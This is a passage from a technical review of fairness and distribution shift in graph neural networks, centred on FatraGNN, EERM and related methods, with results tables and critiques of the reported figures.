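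They trained seven GNNs, four with methods designed for fairness, and ran each three times. To isolate the effect of the graph, they subtracted the score of a network that ignores links from every score. The table gives the average change, in points, from the random split to the shifted one. For tasks with more than two classes, they used an extended version of ΔDP.

| Dataset | Average homophily | Distance between training and test homophily | Change in accuracy | Change in ΔDP |
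|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 0.39 | 0.037 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Tolokers-Fair | 0.58 | 0.082 | −11.0 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | 0.38 | 0.179 | +3.3 | +13.6 |

(The accuracy column uses the micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when each node has one label.)

Pokec-Fair is a clear case of fairness getting worse while accuracy holds. Between the random and shifted splits, the GCN's accuracy relative to the link-free network did not change, but its relative ΔDP rose by 12 points, from 34 points below that network's to 22 points below. The GCN was therefore still fairer than the link-free network on the shifted split by this measure.

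Loveland and Koutra describe the relation between the size of the shift and the loss of fairness as nearly linear. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and the values do not fit a straight line well. The distance grows by 0.045 from the first row to the second, while the change in ΔDP grows by 12 points. From the second row to the third, the distance grows by twice as much, but the change in ΔDP grows by only 5 points.

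In a further test, they rewired links in all three networks to create homophilic and heterophilic versions with shifts of similar size. Relative ΔDP rose by an average of 8.8 points in the homophilic versions and fell by 5.4 in the heterophilic ones. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the network as well as the distance from the training data. The rise in homophilic networks is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a moderate fall in local homophily reduces the bias.

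These experiments measure ΔDP but not ΔEO. If men's and women's actual jobs differ more among users with rare levels of homophily than among other users, even a perfect predictor would have a higher ΔDP on the shifted split. Subtracting the link-free network's score may not remove this effect, because a more accurate model's predictions reflect differences in the true labels more fully.

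## Which methods keep both accuracy and fairness under shift?

Very few experiments measure accuracy and fairness on the same shifted graphs. Li and colleagues ran the most detailed ones to test FatraGNN, a method they designed based on their bounds on ΔEO. They compared it with ordinary GNNs, fairness methods, and one invariant-learning method, EERM, which edits links to create training environments.

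### Training on one community and testing on four others

Li and colleagues' main dataset, Bail, is a network of criminal defendants. The model predicts whether a defendant gets bail, and the sensitive attribute is race. They divided the network with a community-detection algorithm, which looks for groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to other nodes. They trained every method on the largest community, B0, with 4,686 defendants, and tested it on four others with 1,193 to 2,395 defendants each.

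The table compares four of the methods. EDITS is a fairness method that reduces bias in the graph's features and links before a GNN trains on it. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test community | Measure | GCN | EERM | EDITS | FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Accuracy | 72.93 (4.06) | 73.25 (1.40) | 72.69 (1.72) | 74.59 (0.93) |
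| | ΔDP | 4.58 (0.78) | 8.85 (2.57) | 4.35 (1.30) | 1.14 (2.87) |
| | ΔEO | 10.19 (2.30) | 10.93 (2.38) | 9.22 (0.97) | 2.38 (3.19) |
| B2 | Accuracy | 69.88 (0.45) | 70.20 (0.12) | 69.03 (0.16) | 70.46 (0.44) |
| | ΔDP | 6.91 (0.58) | 8.31 (0.50) | 3.20 (3.06) | 0.15 (0.79) |
| | ΔEO | 8.68 (0.20) | 6.29 (0.12) | 2.89 (0.54) | 0.43 (1.14) |
| B3 | Accuracy | 68.56 (4.20) | 70.69 (5.42) | 68.56 (1.82) | 71.65 (4.65) |
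| | ΔDP | 12.72 (2.44) | 5.64 (3.49) | 5.24 (0.03) | 5.02 (3.54) |
| | ΔEO | 14.15 (3.09) | 4.65 (1.21) | 3.08 (0.27) | 2.43 (4.94) |
| B4 | Accuracy | 69.43 (0.48) | 70.90 (1.36) | 68.42 (0.14) | 72.59 (3.39) |
| | ΔDP | 4.49 (1.13) | 7.23 (0.26) | 3.20 (9.10) | 2.48 (3.09) |
| | ΔEO | 8.74 (1.62) | 9.04 (0.86) | 5.60 (7.86) | 2.45 (6.67) |

EERM was more accurate than the GCN on all four communities, but the gain exceeds two standard errors only on B4. Measured by ΔDP, EERM was less fair on B1, B2 and B4 and fairer on B3, and all four differences exceed three standard errors. Its improvements in ΔEO on B2 and B3 are just as clear, while the increases on B1 and B4 are smaller than one standard error.

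Li and colleagues state that EERM was less fair than the GNNs designed for fairness on every test graph, and they attribute this to its inability to learn fair representations. This comparison does not include the GCN. B3 is an exception, since EERM had a lower ΔDP there than three of the four fairness methods.

They repeated the experiment on Credit, a network of credit card users in which the model predicts credit risk and the sensitive attribute is age. EERM had a lower ΔDP than the GCN on all four test communities and a lower ΔEO on three, although several of the GCN's gaps varied widely between runs. On one community, its ΔDP was 9.46 with a standard deviation of 10.06. EERM therefore does not consistently make predictions more or less fair, and there is little reason to expect it to, because its objective does not include the sensitive attribute.

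### Fairness methods under the same shift

The next table shows results averaged over the four test communities of each dataset. FairVGNN hides features that correlate with the sensitive attribute, and CAF trains on counterfactual examples. RFR perturbs the model's weights during training to keep it fair under shift. SAGM is a sharpness-aware method designed only to improve accuracy under shift.

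| Method | Bail: accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO | Credit: accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 73.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| EERM | 71.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 74.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| SAGM | 70.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 73.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| FairVGNN | 68.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 74.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| EDITS | 69.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 74.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| CAF | 68.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 73.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| RFR | 69.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 73.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
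| FatraGNN | 72.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 74.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

(The table leaves out another fairness method, NIFTY. Its ΔDP has the same standard deviation on all four Bail communities and an average that always ends in .21, and its ΔEO shows the same kind of repetition, which suggests a copying error.)

Whether improving fairness reduces accuracy depends on the dataset. On Bail, the methods designed for fairness mostly had smaller gaps than the GCN, but all except FatraGNN were 0.5 to 1.6 points less accurate. On Credit, the fairness methods lost no accuracy, and EDITS and FairVGNN matched EERM's accuracy with about half its ΔEO.

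Averages hide some failures on individual graphs. On B1, FairVGNN had a ΔDP of 11.05, more than twice the GCN's 4.58, so a method designed for fairness can be less fair than an ordinary GNN on an unfamiliar graph. Li and colleagues' tables do not include results for held-out defendants from B0, so they do not show how much of each gap is due to the shift.

A third dataset has a more natural split. Li and colleagues trained models on users of the Slovak social network Pokec from one province and tested them on users from another. The models predicted users' field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. The GCN had an accuracy of 54.83% and a ΔEO of 6.37, RFR had 57.42% and 3.41, and FatraGNN had 62.00% and 1.43. Li and colleagues give no result for EERM, which they found too hard to train on a network of 67,796 users.

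### How FatraGNN works

Li and colleagues' bound on ΔEO for a new graph suggests that the model should be fair on the training graph and that its representations should be similar across the two graphs within each of the four groups formed by label and sensitive attribute. The new graph is unknown during training, so FatraGNN generates unfair graphs to stand in for it.

1. **Adversarial debiasing.** A GNN encodes each node, and a classifier predicts the label from the representation. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the same representation. The encoder trains to help the classifier and to make the discriminator fail.
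2. **Graph generation.** Before training, FatraGNN makes copies of the network with less balanced neighbourhoods. It adds links between people in the same group and removes links between groups, or does the reverse. During training, it switches to a different copy every ten rounds, and a small network alters the node features.
3. **Group alignment.** For each of the four groups, the encoder trains to make representations on the generated graph similar to those on the training graph.

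The feature generator in step 2 maximises

ΔEO on the generated graph − τ · ‖X′ − X‖²

where X contains the original features, X′ the altered ones, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from the originals. EERM's editors search for changes that make the loss unequal across environments, while this generator searches for changes that make the model unfair.

Suppose each defendant has four neighbours of the same race and four of another. Counting the defendant, the shares are 5/9 and 4/9, so the sensitive balance degree u is 0.11. If FatraGNN replaces three of each defendant's cross-group links with same-group links, the shares become 8/9 and 1/9, and u rises to 0.78. If the groups' features differ by 2, the gap after one round of averaging grows from 0.22 to 1.56. A model that treats the groups alike on this graph should also do so when the imbalance is milder.

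The generated nodes keep their old labels, so FatraGNN, like other methods that edit graphs, relies on the assumption that the edits leave the labels correct. This assumption is strong, since FatraGNN worked best when it modified about half of the links. Li and colleagues argue that the edits preserve the important features, citing the fact that accuracy on the generated graphs hardly fell during training. This evidence is weak because the encoder was being trained to represent the generated nodes like the original ones.

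FatraGNN's alignment step also differs from the theory. The bound depends on the distance from each test node to the most similar training node, but FatraGNN maximises the average cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the maximum cosine similarity of 1 but are 9 units apart.

Li and colleagues measured alignment between B0 and each test community by summing the average similarities of the four groups, so the maximum is 4. The scores were between 3.81 and 3.89 with the full method, and between 3.73 and 3.85 without the generation and alignment steps. Even without those steps, the representations were close to perfectly aligned by this measure, so it is unclear how much the alignment contributed. However, they report that removing either generation or alignment clearly worsened results on shifted graphs, and that removing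 the adversary made predictions less fair.

### How reliable are FatraGNN's results?

FatraGNN had the smallest fairness gap in 15 of the 16 comparisons on Bail and Credit and the highest accuracy on seven of the eight test communities. On Bail, its accuracy lead over EERM was within two standard errors on every community, so its main advantage is in fairness.

Some of the fairness figures for Bail cannot be right. ΔDP is an absolute value, so it is never negative. Five non-negative numbers with an average of 0.15 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.34, but the table gives 0.79 for FatraGNN on B2. Three more of its eight gaps on Bail have impossible standard deviations. (The paper's text calls these figures variances. Read that way, two of the four are still impossible.)

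One possible explanation is that Li and colleagues averaged signed differences, which would let opposite biases in different runs cancel. If a model favours one group by 5 points in one run and the other group by 5 points in the next, the signed average is 0, but the average ΔDP is 5 points. FatraGNN's true gaps on Bail could be larger than those in the table.

FatraGNN's figures for Credit do not have this problem, although some other methods have impossible standard deviations there too. Its average ΔEO on Credit was 0.9, compared with 2.4 for FairVGNN. But no method predicted credit risk well. Every method had an AUROC between 60 and 69 on every test community, while random guessing would score 50. A model that gives almost everyone the same prediction will have small fairness gaps, and it can also have reasonable accuracy if one label is much more common. Li and colleagues acknowledge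 that a model that misclassifies everyone has a ΔEO of zero.

### DANCE and AuCoGNN

Two later methods also generate training data and align groups. *DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates data both by altering the graph and by mixing representations inside the model. The mixing is a form of Mixup that prioritises minority groups, because random mixing rarely involves a small group. If a tenth of the nodes belong to the minority, only 19% of random pairs include one of its members, compared with 75% when nodes are drawn equally from both groups.

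DANCE alters the graph through adversarial training, which produces examples that are difficult for the model. In an alignment step, the model also pushes certain pairs of nodes apart, giving priority to pairs with the same sensitive attribute. This likely helps because the model has to find a difference other than the attribute. For example, the model can push apart two people with different labels by encoding race if their races differ, but not if they are the same race. A final term reduces the correlation between the part of the representation that reflects the sensitive attribute and the part used for prediction. According to the paper's plain-language summary, DANCE is meant to handle shifts between communities and over time.

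The group that developed FatraGNN also developed *AuCoGNN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They acknowledge that FatraGNN has trouble generating realistic graphs and keeping different groups apart. AuCoGNN automates graph generation and replaces FatraGNN's alignment step with a contrastive one, which compares similarities within and between groups.

FatraGNN's alignment is perfect even if all nodes have the same representation, a weakness that a contrastive loss corrects. With CIGA's loss, for example, a node that has similarity 1 to its own group and to each of the three others has a loss of 1.39, which falls to 0.74 if its similarity to the other groups is 0. (AuCoGNN's abstract says it maximises the distance within groups and minimises it between them. This is the opposite of what alignment requires, so "distance" is probably a slip for "similarity".) But if the groups are again those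 formed by label and attribute, pushing them all apart also separates people who have the same label but differ in race. That makes race easier to infer from the representations, which FatraGNN's adversary is meant to prevent.

Both papers report improvements over earlier methods, but their abstracts do not give the size of these gains or mention a comparison with invariant learning. The abstracts therefore do not show that either method is better than, for example, CIA-LRA or CaNet. Those two methods were more accurate than EERM in several tests under shift, but their developers did not report fairness.

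### Accuracy against fairness

Li and colleagues' experiments show one source of conflict between accuracy and fairness. They changed the links in two of the Bail test communities to vary how often defendants had neighbours of their own race. ΔEO was usually lowest when neighbourhoods were balanced and rose as they became less so. But the accuracy of FatraGNN's baselines tended to rise as more neighbours came from the same group. Li and colleagues explain that defendants of the same race tend to share a label, so these neighbours help the model predict it. Links within a group also make it easier for the model to tell the groups apart.

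A more general account comes from outside graph learning. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, study images and text and bound both the error and the violation of equalised odds in an unseen environment. Let y be the label, ŷ the prediction, s the sensitive attribute and E the training environment. Their analysis includes the inequality

I(s; ŷ | y) ≤ I(E; ŷ | y) + I(s; ŷ | y, E)

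The left side measures how much the prediction reveals about a person's group once the label is known, and it is zero when equalised odds holds. On the right, the first term measures how much the prediction reveals about the environment, and the second measures how much it reveals about the group within an environment. Invariant learning can reduce the first term but does not directly reduce the second, so an invariant predictor can still have a large ΔEO.

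The full bound on unfairness in a new environment also has a term that no training method can control. It measures how differently the model behaves there for each combination of label and group. The other terms grow when one combination is rare. With two labels and two groups, they are five times as large when the rarest combination makes up 1% of the data as when all four are equally common.

Lian and colleagues' method, PAFDG, minimises

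(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · dependence on group + γ · dependence on environment

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. Suppose one model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and a second is right for 70% of each. For equal-sized groups the error rates are 20% and 30%. If the gap between the groups serves as the fairness term and γ is zero, the first model scores 0.2 whatever the value of λ, and the second scores 0.3 × (1 − λ). The objective selects the second model once λ exceeds one third. It then treats the groups equally by making predictions worse for group A and no better for group B.

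Because users may want different balances, Lian and colleagues compare Pareto fronts, which contain only the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and fairness. On Bail, among the methods other than FatraGNN, average accuracy falls and average fairness, measured by ΔEO, improves from EERM to SAGM to EDITS to RFR. The GCN is not on the front because EERM and SAGM are both more accurate and have a lower ΔEO, so a larger fairness gap does not always come with higher accuracy.

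On real image and text datasets, PAFDG had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than existing methods. But it needs at least two training environments, with labels for both the environment and each person's group. Li and colleagues trained on a single community, so PAFDG would not work in their setting without more data.

### Twelve models tested separately for shift and fairness

GRL-Safety, a 2026 benchmark from Guo and colleagues, covers far more datasets, testing 12 models on 25. Two of the models use only links, three are standard GNNs, two are pretrained without labels and five are graph foundation models. None of them uses invariant learning. OFA, a foundation model that turns different graph tasks into one format, loses the least on the time split of arXiv papers, at 9.61 points.

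To measure fairness, Guo and colleagues compare accuracy on the 20% of test nodes with the most links and the 20% with the fewest. GFT, another foundation model, was 14.58 points more accurate for well-connected nodes on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, but only 3.62 points more accurate on ElePhoto, a network of photography products. A model's accuracy gap on one graph is therefore a poor guide to its gap on another. Guo and colleagues measured these gaps on ordinary test data, so the results do not show whether a shift makes them larger.

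One of the benchmark's shift tests comes close to answering that question. It trains models on the 60% of nodes with the most links and tests them on the 20% with the fewest, so the test data come entirely from the disadvantaged group. GFT lost 1.4 points on the citation network PubMed and about 18 on arXiv. The test measures how models perform on a group missing from the training data, but it defines groups by their number of links rather than by a personal characteristic.

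The only demographic results are for predicting banned crowdworkers, with education as the sensitive attribute. The table orders eight models by AUROC. The third column shows how much the share of banned workers that the model identifies differs between education groups. Equality in this share is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. The last column shows the difference in AUROC between the groups.

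| Model | AUROC | ΔDP | Gap for banned workers | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGRL | 80.41 | 9.65 | 13.33 | 8.30 |
| GIT | 76.66 | 6.86 | 9.77 | 14.06 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.59 | 6.59 | 9.21 | 13.65 |
| GCN | 74.78 | 9.02 | 11.80 | 10.16 |
| GFT | 72.42 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 11.43 |
| GAT | 70.01 | 1.24 | 2.31 | 7.78 |
| UniGraph2 | 69.34 | 2.14 | 3.53 | 9.12 |
| GraphMAE | 68.90 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 11.73 |

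The four models with the highest AUROC have gaps of more than 9 points for banned workers, and the other four have gaps of less than 4. The less accurate models may have smaller gaps because they predict few bans, rather than because they trade accuracy for fairness. A model that predicts very few bans will have a small ΔDP and a small gap for banned workers, because both rates are close to zero in each group. GraphMAE has the smallest ΔDP, but the last column shows that it ranks workers much better in one education group than in the other.

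### Few networks and missing attributes

The evidence on accuracy and fairness under shift thus depends mainly on Li and colleagues' three datasets. Bail and Credit provide eight test communities, but the four from each network share the same features and source, so they are not eight independent tests. Community detection also splits each network by its links rather than by a change a deployer would expect, such as a new city or a later year.

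FatraGNN also requires every training node's sensitive attribute. The discriminator, the link edits and the alignment all use it, and later methods also depend on groups. In practice this information is often missing. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American lenders, who must treat applicants fairly without asking for their race, religion or sex. Job applicants may also withhold such details because they fear discrimination.

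Their method has two stages. The first infers the missing attribute from features and links. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into hidden variables from which it can reconstruct them. The model assumes that a hidden variable Z determines the sensitive attribute S, that S influences the links A, and that S and A together influence the features X. The joint probability of all four is then

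P(Z) · P(S | Z) · P(A | S) · P(X | S, A)

A penalty discourages any relation between Z and the label, because inferring someone's race from a bank's decision to refuse a loan would build the bank's bias into the estimate. The penalty uses the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of Z and any function of the label. Maximal correlation detects relations that ordinary correlation misses. For example, if Z is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the label is Z², the ordinary correlation is 0, but the maximal correlation is 1.

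The second stage splits each node's representation into several components and looks for the one that reflects the inferred attribute. It keeps this component, which may also contain useful information such as which school a person attended, and tries to remove only its link to the attribute. Because the first stage comes before the second, the model cannot appear fair by moving people between inferred groups. In experiments on three datasets, *fairGNN-WOD* was fairer than the methods it was compared with and about as accurate.

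The penalty in the first stage can work against the method's purpose. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a positive label and the groups are the same size, the true attribute has a correlation of 0.2 with the label, so an estimate of the attribute that is independent of the label can't be exactly right. The inferred groups may also correspond to age or region, for example, rather than race. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that finds groups from links alone.

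Errors in the inferred attribute also make predictions look fairer than they are. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 20 points in their rate of positive predictions, and the inferred attribute is right for 80% of each group, regardless of the prediction. The inferred groups then differ by only 12 points. The patterns used to infer the attribute can also change under a distribution shift, so estimates that were accurate on the training graph may be much less accurate on a new one.
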